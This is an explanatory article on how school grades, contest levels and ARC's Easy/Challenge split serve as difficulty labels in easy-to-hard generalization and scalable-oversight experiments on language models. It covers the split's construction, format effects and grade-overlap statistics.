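# School grades and competition tiers as difficulty labels in language model research

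## What a ready-made difficulty label is and why experiments use one

A ready-made difficulty label is an indication of a question's difficulty that existed before anyone used the question to study a language model. It may be the school grade an examiner wrote the question for, the education level of the exam it comes from, the contest it appeared in, or an easy/hard split that came with the dataset. Researchers use these labels to compare how models do on easy and hard questions, and to test whether a model that has learned only from easy questions can answer hard ones.

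An American third-grade science test asks what happens to a ball rolling along the ground when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving. The correct answer, out of four choices, is that it speeds up. A college physics course might ask for the kinetic energy of a particle moving at six tenths of the speed of light, as a fraction of its rest energy. The answer is one quarter. A researcher who labels the first question "easy" and the second "hard" usually has no record of how many people answered either one correctly. The researcher infers from the grade and the course that nearly everyone who can work out the particle's energy could also answer the question about the ball, but that the reverse is not true.

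That inference is hardly in doubt for people, but it is less secure for a model. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reports that two large open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, got the ball question wrong. The question is in ARC (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge), a set of 7,787 school science questions from 2018. Anyone who puts the two questions into one experiment also assumes that "third grade" and "college" lie on a single scale, although different people assigned the two labels for different purposes.

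### Scalable oversight and the easy-to-hard experiment

Much of the interest in such splits comes from scalable oversight, the AI safety problem of how to supervise a model on tasks whose answers people cannot reliably check. Training usually depends on human judgement. People write answers for the model to imitate, or they rate its answers and the training reinforces the ones they liked. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treated the difficulty largely as the expense of frequent human evaluation. It described a cleaning robot that had to learn from very few detailed human evaluations, and suggested simple experiments in which a program is shown its reward on only a random tenth of its attempts.

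In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) consider a harder case, in which systems may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also concerns tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. Spending more on checking would not solve the problem in these cases, because no checker is good enough.

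One hope is that people could supply correct answers only on easy tasks, where they are able to, and the model would apply what it learned to hard tasks. Researchers use the term easy-to-hard generalization for how well a model does on hard questions after training or prompting with only easy ones.

A typical experiment starts with a set of questions with known answers. The researcher splits them by a label, for example into high school exams (easy) and college exams (hard), and sometimes sets a middle band aside. The model then learns from the easy questions alone, either through training, where the researcher adjusts the model's internal weights using easy questions and their answers, or through prompting, where a few easy questions and their answers appear before the test question. Finally, the model answers the hard questions and the researcher marks its answers against the key.

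A model's score on the hard questions means little by itself. It might get 58% of the college questions right because the easy examples helped, or because it could already answer them. The researcher tests two more versions of the model on the same questions. One had no training examples, which sets a floor, and the other learned from hard questions with correct answers, which sets a ceiling. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the floor is 50% and the ceiling 60%. Training on easy questions then raised the score by eight points, compared with ten for training on hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) calls this share, here 80%, the supervision gap recovered (SGR). The SGR is less reliable when the floor and ceiling are close. If the ceiling were only 52%, a one-point change in the model's score would change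 the SGR by 50 percentage points.

The versions should also differ only in the difficulty of their training data. In one experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI controlled for other differences by cutting every training set to the same size, training only on correct answers and using the same test set for every version.

Experiments differ in how much the model may see of the hard problems during training. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) include hard problems in training, but without their solutions. They compare this to the open problems of mathematics, which people can state but have not solved.

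### Why the hard questions need known answers

The comparison with open problems is limited because the experiment needs an answer key for the hard problems. The researcher uses the key to mark the model's answers and to train the version of the model that sets the ceiling. No key would exist in a real case of oversight beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and use the true answers for scientific purposes only. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, where they keep the true answers for testing.

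In this literature, "hard" therefore means hard for most people but already solved by someone. Bowman and colleagues accept the same restriction in a different kind of experiment. They choose tasks that specialists can do but unaided non-specialists and current AI systems cannot, so that someone can still tell whether the supervision worked.

Hase and colleagues note that their results may not extend to questions that people cannot reliably answer with any amount of effort, such as unsolved scientific ones. They also could not rule out that the test questions were in the models' original training data. Solutions to questions that people have already solved are often on the internet, and a model that reproduces a memorized solution has not generalized. Burns and colleagues describe a broader concern, that today's models are trained on a great deal of expert human work, which may make expert-level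 answers unusually easy to draw out of them. No comparable body of superhuman work exists for training future models.

Exam questions are also convenient for reasons unrelated to difficulty. For instance, each has a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues argue that this and similar properties of the usual datasets make the methods tested on them look better than they are. They built more demanding datasets, in which some statements had no objective truth value or an irrelevant feature of the text stood out more than correctness did. None of the techniques they tried, including training on easy data, performed reliably on these datasets.

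### The reasons for borrowing a label

A ready-made label saves researchers the work of measuring difficulty themselves. Burns and colleagues note that most datasets lack difficulty information. They had GPT-4 compare pairs of questions and pick the easier one, then turned its choices into scores. Long questions tended to get high difficulty scores, though some were easy for smaller models because they supplied more context. In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) also found that fine-grained difficulty labels were lacking, and computed numerical ones for six datasets from records of past performance. To estimate difficulty, Kordi and colleagues collected the answers of thousands of models from a public leaderboard, because running the models themselves would have been too expensive.

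Borrowed labels also cover large numbers of questions. ARC has 7,787 questions, and MATH, a collection of contest problems, has 12,500, each with a level from 1 to 5. Paying experts to rate that many would be a serious expense for any research group.

Ready-made labels are also usually set without reference to the model under test. An examiner who wrote a question for eighth graders knew nothing about the model, and a researcher cannot change the grade afterwards to improve a result, though the researcher still chooses where to divide easy from hard. If "hard" meant "whatever this model gets wrong", the untrained model would score badly on the hard questions by definition. Almost any change to the model would then look like progress, because some of its errors were bad luck and might not recur. ARC's division into Easy and Challenge questions is a partial exception, since two simple programs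 produced it, though neither was a modern language model.

A school grade or contest level is relevant to arguments about oversight because it stands in for who could have written a correct answer. The year in which an exam took place would be just as free, plentiful and independent of the model, but it wouldn't support such an argument. Hase and colleagues explicitly want to distinguish easy from hard "in terms of human ability to correctly label the data". The argument is that people can reliably supply correct answers to the easy questions but not to the hard ones, and a model that learned from the easy answers still does well on the hard questions, so people can use questions they can answer to improve a model on questions they can't reliably answer.

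The experiment tests only the model's performance. The claims about people come from the label, and usually nobody checks them on the questions used. Sun and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume good human supervision on easy tasks. Some coarse evidence supports the claim that people struggle with hard ones. Hase and colleagues cite a finding that people with or studying for doctorates err on as many as 40% of sufficiently specialized physics problems. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gave their benchmark MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, to online workers without special training. The workers got 34.5% right, compared with 25% for guessing and an estimated 90% or so for experts. So most people could not write the answer key to MMLU. But the 34.5% is an average over everything from elementary mathematics to professional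 law, so it doesn't show that people who fail on the college questions would succeed on the high school ones, which a split between high school and college requires.

Kordi and colleagues argue that what people find difficult is a poor guide to what models find difficult, and they prefer to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. This is a strong objection to human labels in studies of how far training generalizes across questions that are increasingly difficult for the model. It is less of a problem for research on oversight. Any teacher can mark the question about the rolling ball, so supervising it is not a problem, however many models miss it. Oversight research needs labels that accurately reflect what people find difficult, but the labels are usually based on a guess.

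### What to ask of a label

The accuracy of the guess depends on where the label came from, starting with who assigned it. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, took ARC's grades from the examiners who wrote the questions and had some knowledge of what pupils can do. Labels can also come from volunteers, dataset compilers or computer programs.

Difficulty labels also differ in what they apply to, which may be a single item, a whole exam or a whole dataset. In MMLU, "High School" and "College" are parts of a subject's name, so every question in High School Psychology has the same level, whether it is the easiest in the set or the hardest. Even a label on a single item can describe a different task from the one the model is given. Burns and colleagues used chess puzzles with difficulty ratings from the website Lichess. Each rating describes the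 entire sequence of moves, but their model had to find only the first move.

A difficulty label is also relative to a group of people, so two labels with the same wording can describe very different questions. A school grade refers to pupils of a certain age who have had the lessons. A contest level refers to students who chose to enter a mathematics contest, and most adults may be unable to solve a problem that is "easy" for those students.

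The number of steps in a difficulty label limits what an experiment can detect. A split into high school and college has two steps, the MATH levels have five, and ARC's grades, which run from third to ninth, have seven. With two steps, a researcher can learn that a model did well on "hard" questions but not whether those questions were slightly or vastly harder than the ones it learned from. More steps help only if their size is known.

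### Ordinal labels, measured scales and rank correlation

Grades, education levels and contest levels are ordinal, meaning that they rank questions by difficulty but do not specify how far apart the levels are. Suppose that 90% of a group of students solve a typical Level 1 problem, and that the figures for Levels 2 to 5 are 85%, 80%, 50% and 20%. The solve rate falls by five percentage points from Level 2 to Level 3 and by thirty from Level 3 to Level 4, though each step is one level. If the figures were instead 90%, 70%, 50%, 45% and 40%, the labels would be the same, but the drop from Level 3 to Level 4 would be only five points. Success on Level 4 by a model that learned from Levels 1 to 3 would therefore be much more impressive in the first case than in the second.

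On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. The Elo rating for chess players, which Lichess extends to puzzles, is an interval scale. By the standard formula, a player rated 200 points above a puzzle should solve it about 76% of the time, whether the ratings are 1200 and 1000 or 2200 and 2000.

Burns and colleagues could therefore measure how far the benefits of training extended to harder puzzles. They trained models on puzzles rated below various cutoffs between 800 and 1300. The models generally improved on puzzles somewhat above their training range, often up to about 1500 or higher. On puzzles above 2000, they did no better than models without the training, and sometimes slightly worse. If the puzzles had been labelled only "easy" or "hard", the conclusion would have depended on where someone drew the line. Training may well transfer differently in chess than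 in school science, so this result does not refute the more favourable ones from exam questions, but it does give a reason to want labels that show how much harder the test questions are than the training questions.

A difficulty label that only puts questions in order can still be compared with another measure by rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures agree on the order of the same items. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0. The usual version, Spearman's, replaces each value by its rank. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose a label ranks five questions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the share of people who fail each question ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four questions are out of place by one rank, so the squared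 differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

Rank correlation uses only the order of the levels, so unequal steps between them don't affect it. But a label with few levels leaves many questions tied, which lowers the correlation even when the label makes no mistakes. If a label splits a large set into equal halves, "easy" and "hard", and every hard question really is harder than every easy one, its rank correlation with a fine-grained measure of difficulty is still only about 0.87.

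## ARC Easy and ARC Challenge: a split made by two simple programs

ARC's division into an Easy set and a Challenge set is a difficulty label with two levels. Clark and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made the split by running two simple question-answering programs on all 7,787 questions, with no involvement from teachers or pupils. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy set. Researchers still treat the split as a scale of difficulty. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for a family of fine-tuning methods, describes ARC as "split into two difficulties".

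ARC's questions are all multiple choice, usually with four options, and none needs a diagram. About two thirds came from one anonymous supplier of exam material, and most of the rest from American state exams. Programs that merely looked up text could already answer a large share of the questions on such exams, so a system's total score could rise year after year while the remaining questions stayed unsolved. The separate Challenge set was meant to steer research by making that visible.

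### The two filters

The first program uses retrieval to check, in effect, whether somebody on the web has written the answer in roughly the words of the exam. It searches a collection of web text containing 50 billion tokens (roughly, words). For each option, it sends the question and the option as one query to an ordinary search engine and finds the best-matching sentence that shares at least one significant word with the question and at least one with the option. The search engine's score for that sentence becomes the option's score, and the program picks the option with the highest score.

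The second program uses the same text but doesn't look for a sentence that states the answer. It measures how strongly the words of the question are associated with the words of each option, using pointwise mutual information (PMI). For two words or short phrases x and y,

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of finding x and y in the text, and p(x, y) is the probability of finding both within the same ten-word window. If x and y occurred independently, p(x, y) would equal p(x) times p(y), so the ratio would be 1 and the PMI would be 0. In an invented example, "barometer" has a probability of one in 100,000 and "pressure" one in 1,000, so by chance they would share one window in 100 million. If they share one in a million, the ratio is 100 and the PMI, with natural logarithms, is about 4.6. For each answer option, the program averages the PMI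 over every pairing of a word or short phrase from the question with one from the option. It then picks the option with the highest average.

A question is labeled Easy if either program answers it correctly, even by luck. Two programs guessing independently among four options would produce at least one correct answer 44% of the time (1 − 0.75²). On the test questions, the retrieval program answered about 74% of the Easy set correctly and the co-occurrence program about 78%. Every Easy question was answered correctly by at least one program, so both must have been correct on about 52% of the set and only one on the other 48%.

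### The barometer and the mineral

Clark and colleagues illustrate the sorting with two questions. One asks whether a barometer measures the speed, pressure, humidity or temperature of air. The retrieval program finds sentences such as "Air pressure is measured with a barometer", and the co-occurrence program finds that "barometer" and "pressure" appear together unusually often. Both programs answer correctly, so the question goes in the Easy set.

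The other question asks which property of a mineral people can determine just by looking at it: lustre, mass, weight or hardness. The answer is lustre, the way a surface reflects light. No sentence in the web text states that people can determine lustre by looking, and "mineral" is strongly associated with wrong options such as "hardness". Both programs fail, so the question goes into the Challenge set.

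A child might well find the mineral question no harder than the barometer question. A child who has never heard of a barometer can only guess what it measures, but one who is unsure what lustre means can still rule out mass and weight, which require a scale, and perhaps hardness, which requires a scratch test. This is speculation, since Clark and colleagues give no pupils' results for either question, but the programs had no information about pupils either. The grade levels assigned by the examiners hardly differ between the sets, with eighth-grade questions making up 41% of each.

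### The 2018 scores and the selection effect

Clark and colleagues then tested several more systems, including neural networks that had done well on other reading tests. Most scored between 55% and 65% on the Easy set. On the Challenge set, the best reached 27.1%, and none did significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing.

The two programs that had defined the split scored 1% and 2% on the Challenge set, far worse than guessing, because the set consists of the questions they got wrong. (Their scores were above zero because a program that tied between several options received partial credit.) Clark and colleagues ran the retrieval program again with a different collection of text, 14 million science-related sentences. Its score rose from 1% to 20% on the Challenge set and fell from 74% to 63% on the Easy set. The original gap between its Easy and Challenge scores was too wide because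 Clark and colleagues had sorted the questions by the program's own successes and failures, including accidental ones.

That selection effect doesn't explain the whole difference, because a 42-point gap remained after the change of text. *Improving Retrieval-Based Question Answering with Deep Inference Models* (Pîrtoacă, Rebedea and Rușeți, 2018) reports a similar gap for its own retrieval program, which searched mainly Wikipedia and scored 61% on the Easy set and 24% on the Challenge set. Challenge questions are therefore harder for this kind of search in general, not just for a search of the original web text.

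From a sample, Clark and colleagues estimated that their science sentences mention knowledge relevant to about 95% of the Challenge questions, so missing information is not the main reason programs find these questions hard. One question asks what happens to a rocket's mass and weight once it escapes Earth's gravity. No sentence describes the rocket, but one states that a person travelling to the Moon would change in weight and not in mass. A reader could work out the answer from that, but a program looking for a close match in wording would probably miss it.

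The other systems' failure is weaker evidence that the questions are hard in some broader sense. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all of these systems began with a simple retrieval step, so they shared a weakness with one of the filters. The exception, TableILP, reasoned over tables of science facts and scored 36% on the Easy set and 27% on the Challenge set. We would expect a gap as small as these nine points if the split mostly measures retrieval, but the result is hard to interpret because the tables covered too little science for TableILP to do well on either set.

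### What Challenge questions require

Clark and colleagues wanted the Challenge set to demand reasoning, and they classified 100 of its questions by the types of knowledge and reasoning involved. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) objected in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* that these types had no clear definitions. They wrote definitions and had ten annotators label 192 Challenge questions, with at least three labeling each question.

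The most common kind of knowledge was "basic facts", such as which element makes up most of the air. The annotators agreed reasonably well about knowledge, but not about reasoning. They were unanimous on the main type of reasoning for only 27 of the 192 questions. A majority chose "multihop reasoning" (combining two or more separate facts) for just six questions, and never unanimously. Their instructions used the mineral question as the example of this type.

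Boratko and colleagues point out that the reasoning needed to answer a question depends on the available text. One Challenge question asks how giant redwoods change energy from one form to another. Matching words is enough if the text includes a sentence about trees changing solar energy into chemical energy, but if the sentence mentions only plants, the reader also needs to know that trees are plants. The same question could therefore have ended up in either set, depending on which sentences were in the web text.

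Boratko and colleagues also tested how much of the difficulty lay in the search. A neural reading program answered 7 of 47 questions correctly when given the sentences that a standard search returned, and 27 when given sentences that the annotators had picked out, often after rewording the search. The sample is small and covers questions for which people had managed to find useful text, but the reading program was the same both times, so the 20 additional correct answers came from better search alone. The researchers did not label any Easy questions, so their study can't show whether Challenge questions need more reasoning than Easy ones.

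### Scoring the options separately or together

Language models' scores on ARC depend heavily on how the researcher presents the options. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) shows one ARC question in both of the usual formats. The question asks which factor will most likely cause a fever, and the options include a bacterial population in the bloodstream and a leg muscle relaxing after exercise. In one format, the prompt contains the question and all four options, lettered A to D, and the researcher checks which letter the model assigns the highest probability. In the other, the prompt contains only the question, and the researcher separately calculates the probability of each option's text as a continuation, usually adjusting for length.

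Separate scoring is still useful for testing weaker models. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such tests, compared 15 models on the Challenge set. The eight weakest did about as well as guessing when they had to choose a letter, but better when the options were scored separately. They knew some of the science but could not yet handle the multiple-choice format.

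Scoring each answer option separately creates an artificial obstacle for stronger models. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) gives the example "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" with the option "puppy", which is correct if the other options are a chicken and a lizard but not if they are a horse and an elephant. Borchmann estimates that 21% of Easy questions and 31% of Challenge questions can hardly be answered without seeing the other options.

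The estimate is rough because GPT-4o classified the questions after seeing some worked examples, and some of its classifications are debatable. For example, it classified a question about the best description of an atom's structure as impossible to answer without comparing all the options, although a reader who knows some physics could recognize a good description on its own. The annotations by Boratko and colleagues are a partial check. One of their reasoning types, "question logic", covers questions that make no sense without their options. When they combined the annotators' rankings, this was the main type for 63 of the Challenge questions they annotated, or about a third, though a majority of annotators agreed on it for only 33.

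The two programs that split the questions in 2018 also scored each answer option separately, which probably explains why questions that require a comparison are more common in the Challenge set.

Showing the answer options together raised Llama 3.1 70B's Challenge score from 64% to 93%. Easy scores rose much less, so the gap between the two sets shrank, by up to a factor of six among the models Borchmann tested. Borchmann concludes that the Challenge set's difficulty came mainly from the evaluation method.

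The questions that need a comparison can't explain the whole gap between the two sets. A model that guessed on every one of them and answered everything else correctly would score about 84% on the Easy set and 77% on the Challenge set, a gap of less than eight points. Real gaps under separate scoring are often between 20 and 30 points. Wording probably accounts for much of the rest. Gu and colleagues observe that the answer options in the Challenge set, as in two similar datasets, tend to contain words that a model is unlikely to produce, such as "whirlpool bath" where one would expect "bathtub". The co-occurrence filter would have tended to keep such questions, since it removed those whose correct answer had the strongest association with the question. Scoring each option by how naturally it follows the question may therefore put a modern model at much the same disadvantage as the 2018 program.

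### Whether the split still separates anything

Recent models still show a large gap in some evaluations. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) tested a range of open models on both sets, and the stronger ones of seven to nine billion parameters scored around 80% on the Easy set and between 55% and 60% on the Challenge set. These results almost certainly come from scoring each answer option separately. One of the models, Qwen3.5 9B, got 77% on MMLU, which includes college and professional subjects, but only 57% on the Challenge set, which is school science. It got 49% on a version of MMLU with separately scored options.

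The table compares scores from both formats. The last column is the share of Challenge questions a model missed divided by the share of Easy questions it missed.

| Model | Tested by | Options shown together? | Easy (%) | Challenge (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gu and colleagues | No | 84.0 | 54.2 | 29.8 | 2.9 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | Vollmer | Probably not | 81.7 | 54.8 | 26.9 | 2.5 |
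| Falcon-H1 7B | Vollmer | Probably not | 82.4 | 59.9 | 22.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Vollmer | Probably not | 79.1 | 56.7 | 22.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Gu and colleagues | Yes | 92.4 | 79.3 | 13.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | Gu and colleagues | Yes | 97.7 | 93.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

The gap in percentage points nearly disappears for Llama 3 70B, as any such gap must when both scores approach 100%, but the ratio of errors does not shrink. The model missed 2.3% of the Easy questions and 6.3% of the Challenge questions, so it was still almost three times as likely to miss a Challenge question. These are different models tested by different people, and the ratio is only one way to compare the sets. Even so, the figures are evidence against the strongest reading of Borchmann's conclusion. The format exaggerated the difference between the two sets, but Challenge questions remain harder for models on average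 when the options are visible.

Models have little room left to improve on the Challenge set. Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, has an error rate of 6.3%, or about 74 wrong answers on the 1,172 test questions. Much smaller models now come close. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the small model Gemma-4-E4B correctly answered 91% of a sample of 500 Challenge questions without any examples. An easy-to-hard experiment on a strong current model therefore has little distance between its floor and its ceiling.

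Small differences in Challenge scores are also hard to trust, because the marking method can affect scores more than anything in the table does. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average scores between 70.5% and 89.7% for five models that answered directly. When the same models wrote out their reasoning first, a marking program that read only the first character of each response scored four of them below chance. Better marking of the same responses raised the scores by more than 60 points on average.

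### A practical filter

Clark and colleagues wrote that their definition "only approximates the informal goal of it being a 'hard' question" and defended it as a practical and useful filter, citing the low scores of other systems. The defence largely succeeds for their purpose, because the Challenge set did hold the questions that the lookup methods of 2018 could not answer. Their evidence was partly circular, since most of those systems used retrieval, but the gap between Easy and Challenge scores persisted when the retrieval program searched other text and when Pîrtoacă and colleagues built their own.

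The defence doesn't cover later uses of the label. How hard a question is to answer by lookup depends on the text available and the method of searching it. Language models have been trained on far more text than the 2018 programs could search, and they can combine what they learned from it. *Arkios* (2026) reports that its small English-Nepali model beat three older models of similar size on both sets, and attributes part of the lead to training text that resembled school science. Researchers who want to know what is hard for current models can measure it directly, as Kordi and colleagues did when they used models' answers to sort ARC's questions into ten bins.

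The more serious problem for research on oversight is that the label doesn't measure how hard a question is for people. A science teacher could write the answer key for the Challenge set as reliably as for the Easy set. Training a model on Easy questions and testing it on Challenge questions can show whether learning carries over from questions that a text search could answer in 2018 to questions that it could not, but it doesn't test whether supervision works on questions that people can't check.

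## School grades and education levels: from third grade to college

ARC's questions are also labelled with the school grade for which examiners wrote them, from third (aged about eight) to ninth (about fourteen). A question's grade depends heavily on when schools teach the topic, and children in the same grade differ so much that abilities in neighbouring grades overlap considerably. Grade is therefore an imperfect guide to difficulty, though it may seem safer than relying on the failures of two simple programs.

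### What a grade mark records

Examiners write questions for each grade about material that schools teach by the end of that grade. If a state's schools teach the phases of the moon in third grade and electric circuits in fifth, a question that asks only what a battery does will be labeled fifth grade, while a tricky question about the moon will be labeled third grade even if most third graders get it wrong. Examiners presumably try to write questions that suit the age group, so the grade label carries some information about difficulty, but it doesn't measure how many pupils answered correctly.

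Hase and colleagues use the grade as one of several measures of hardness, and define it by the education level that would typically enable someone to answer the question. For ARC they also use a difficulty rating from 1 to 3 and a rating from 1 to 5 for the cognitive skill a question requires, from remembering to evaluating. They suggest that a question can be hard because it requires special training, it takes a long time to answer, people are unsure of their answers or disagree about them, or the only reliable method is expensive. A school grade mainly reflects how much training a person needs.

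The grade labels that Clark and colleagues used also come from about twenty exam programmes, including tests from states such as Alaska and Florida, an American national assessment and an international one. Two examiners could therefore assign the same question to different grades just because their schools teach the topic in different years.

### Grades in the Easy and Challenge sets

Clark and colleagues counted the questions from each grade in both of ARC's sets. The last column of the table follows from their counts.

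| Grade | Challenge questions | Easy questions | Share of the grade in the Challenge set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94 | 176 | 35 |
| 4 | 233 | 591 | 28 |
| 5 | 506 | 1,101 | 31 |
| 6 | 84 | 179 | 32 |
| 7 | 372 | 557 | 40 |
| 8 | 1,072 | 2,139 | 33 |
| 9 | 229 | 454 | 34 |
| All | 2,590 | 5,197 | 33 |

The share of questions in the Challenge set, shown in the last column, does not rise steadily from grade to grade, as it would if the two labels measured the same thing. A third-grade question is slightly more likely to be in the Challenge set than an eighth-grade one, and only the seventh grade stands out.

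The mean grade of the Challenge set is

(3 × 94 + 4 × 233 + 5 × 506 + 6 × 84 + 7 × 372 + 8 × 1,072 + 9 × 229) / 2,590 = 17,489 / 2,590 ≈ 6.75

The same calculation for the Easy set gives 34,568 / 5,197, or about 6.65, so the two averages differ by a tenth of a grade. The rank correlation between a question's grade and its set is about 0.02, which is almost zero. Splitting ARC by grade therefore tests something different from splitting it by set, although researchers label the halves easy and hard in both cases.

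The questions are also spread very unevenly across grades. Grades 5 and 8 supply 62% of them and grade 6 only 3%, probably because of when American schools hold science exams. ARC's scale has seven grades, but a researcher who wants plenty of questions at each level has to merge some grades. Hase and colleagues count grades 3 to 5 as easy, 6 and 7 as medium, and 8 as hard.

Clark and colleagues remark that the grades overlap substantially in difficulty, since "each grade level contains a mixture of easy and difficult questions". They cite the similar distribution of grades in the two sets as a sign of this. That similarity is weak evidence about how difficult pupils find the questions. It shows that the two lookup programs failed on third-grade questions about as often as on eighth-grade questions, but a text search doesn't benefit from a topic being taught early. Children's test scores are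 better evidence.

### How much neighbouring grades overlap

A third grader's score on a third-grade test and a fourth grader's score on a fourth-grade test are not directly comparable, because the tests differ in content and difficulty. Test publishers address this with a vertical scale, a single score scale that covers several grades. One common way to build it is to put some of the same questions in both grades' tests. Publishers then use how much better the fourth graders do on those questions to set how far apart the two groups are on the scale.

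In *Performance Trajectories and Performance Gaps as Achievement Effect-Size Benchmarks for Educational Interventions*, Bloom, Hill and colleagues (2008) used such scales to measure how much American pupils gain in a year. They collected results from seven tests, six of which covered science, that publishers had tried out on national samples. For each pair of neighbouring grades, they divided the difference between the average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within a grade. On one reading test, for example, the average was 550 at the end of kindergarten and 614 a year later, and the standard deviation was about 46 in both grades, so the gain was 64/46, or about 1.4 standard deviations.

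The gains in science were much smaller, and they shrank as pupils got older. The table shows the gains that Bloom and colleagues report. The last column is calculated from those gains, assuming that scores within each grade follow a bell curve.

| Grades compared | Average gain in science (standard deviations) | Lower-grade pupils who score above the higher grade's average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.58 | 28 |
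| 2 and 3 | 0.48 | 32 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.37 | 36 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.40 | 34 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.27 | 39 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.28 | 39 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.26 | 40 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.22 | 41 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.19 | 42 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.15 | 44 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.04 | 48 |

The percentages assume that scores follow a bell curve. If third graders average 500 points with a standard deviation of 100, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations puts the fourth-grade average at 537, and 36% of third graders score higher than that. If the eleventh-grade average were 800, the twelfth-grade average would be only 804, and 48% of eleventh graders would score higher, compared with 50% if the two grades were identical.

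The percentages also apply, roughly, to single questions. If every pupil above a certain score answers a science question correctly and every pupil below it gets it wrong, then a question that half of all fourth graders can answer can also be answered by 36% of third graders. For a question that half of all twelfth graders can answer, the figure for eleventh graders is 48%. In practice, able pupils make careless mistakes and weaker ones guess well, which would narrow the differences further. On this evidence, a one-grade difference between questions predicts little about how many children can answer them, and almost nothing between eleventh and twelfth grade.

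Grade labels are more informative when the grades are further apart. The spread of scores is about the same in every grade, so we can add up the yearly gains. From third to eighth grade they come to 1.58 standard deviations, so only about 6% of third graders would score above the average eighth grader. Hase and colleagues' distinction between easy and hard ARC questions is therefore real for children. But their easy band is wide. Pupils gain 0.77 standard deviations between third and fifth grade, which are both in the easy band. That is almost as much as the 0.81 they gain between fifth grade and eighth grade, which is in the hard band, and more than the 0.60 they gain in the four years from eighth grade to twelfth.

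Questions within one exam also vary in difficulty. Suppose that 90% of pupils answer an exam's easiest question correctly and 40% answer its hardest. These percentages are invented but not extreme for a school test. Under the same simplified assumptions, the two questions are about 1.5 standard deviations apart, nearly as far as the average third grader is from the average eighth grader. If a third-grade exam and an eighth-grade exam both had this range, the hardest third-grade question would be about as difficult as the easiest eighth-grade one. Most eighth-grade questions would still be harder than most third-grade ones, but a question would often be harder than one from the next grade up.

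Bloom and colleagues also report that, in a national reading assessment, eighth graders from families poor enough to qualify for free or cheaper school meals scored 0.66 standard deviations below other eighth graders. That gap is nearly as large as the average reading gain over all of high school, from the end of eighth grade to the end of twelfth, which was 0.68 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different tests, but it shows how little one can infer about what a particular eighth grader can do from their grade alone.

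### How firm these figures are

Other data confirm that gains get smaller with age. One publisher's manual, quoted by Bloom and colleagues, notes "increasing overlap in the score distribution of adjacent grades" and says that all publishers had been finding this slowdown for 25 years. *Benchmarks for Expected Annual Academic Growth for Students in the Bottom Quartile* reports the same pattern for low-scoring pupils. *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments* (Dadey and Briggs, 2012) examined the reading and mathematics tests of 16 American states from third to eighth grade. The yearly gain fell in almost all of them, on average by 0.20 standard deviations in reading and 0.24 in mathematics from the earliest grade-to-grade step to the last.

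How much pupils gain in a particular year is much less certain. In mathematics, the gain from fifth to sixth grade was 0.06 standard deviations in one state and 0.84 in another. By the calculation used above, 48% of fifth graders in the first state would outscore the average sixth grader, compared with 20% in the second. Dadey and Briggs tried to explain such differences by features such as the season in which a state held its tests and the statistical model behind its scale. These features and the grade itself together accounted for only 17% of the variation in gains in reading and 32% in mathematics. We can't tell from these results how much of the remaining variation is real learning and how much comes from the way each state built its scale, but in either case "one grade harder" has no fixed size.

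The step between eleventh and twelfth grade may be larger than 0.04 on questions about what twelfth graders have just studied. Bloom and colleagues warn that broad tests may contain too little advanced material to measure what older pupils learn. A general science test, for example, could easily miss most of a year of chemistry. Pupils who are about to leave school may also not try very hard on the test.

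Differences in average scores between grades also depend on which pupils are still in school. In two large cities, Bloom and colleagues compared these differences with the gains of pupils they could follow from one year to the next. For most grades, the two were similar. But in one of the cities, tenth graders scored 0.36 standard deviations above ninth graders, while pupils who took the test in both years improved by only 0.08. Bloom and colleagues suggest that weaker pupils had dropped out once they were old enough, which raised the tenth-grade average.

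The same effect must be much larger between high school and college, since many people never go to college. If college students do better than high school students on a question, it is partly because of what college taught them and partly because of who got in. None of these tests continues past twelfth grade, so they don't measure the step from high school to college, which researchers use most often when they want hard questions for experiments on language models.

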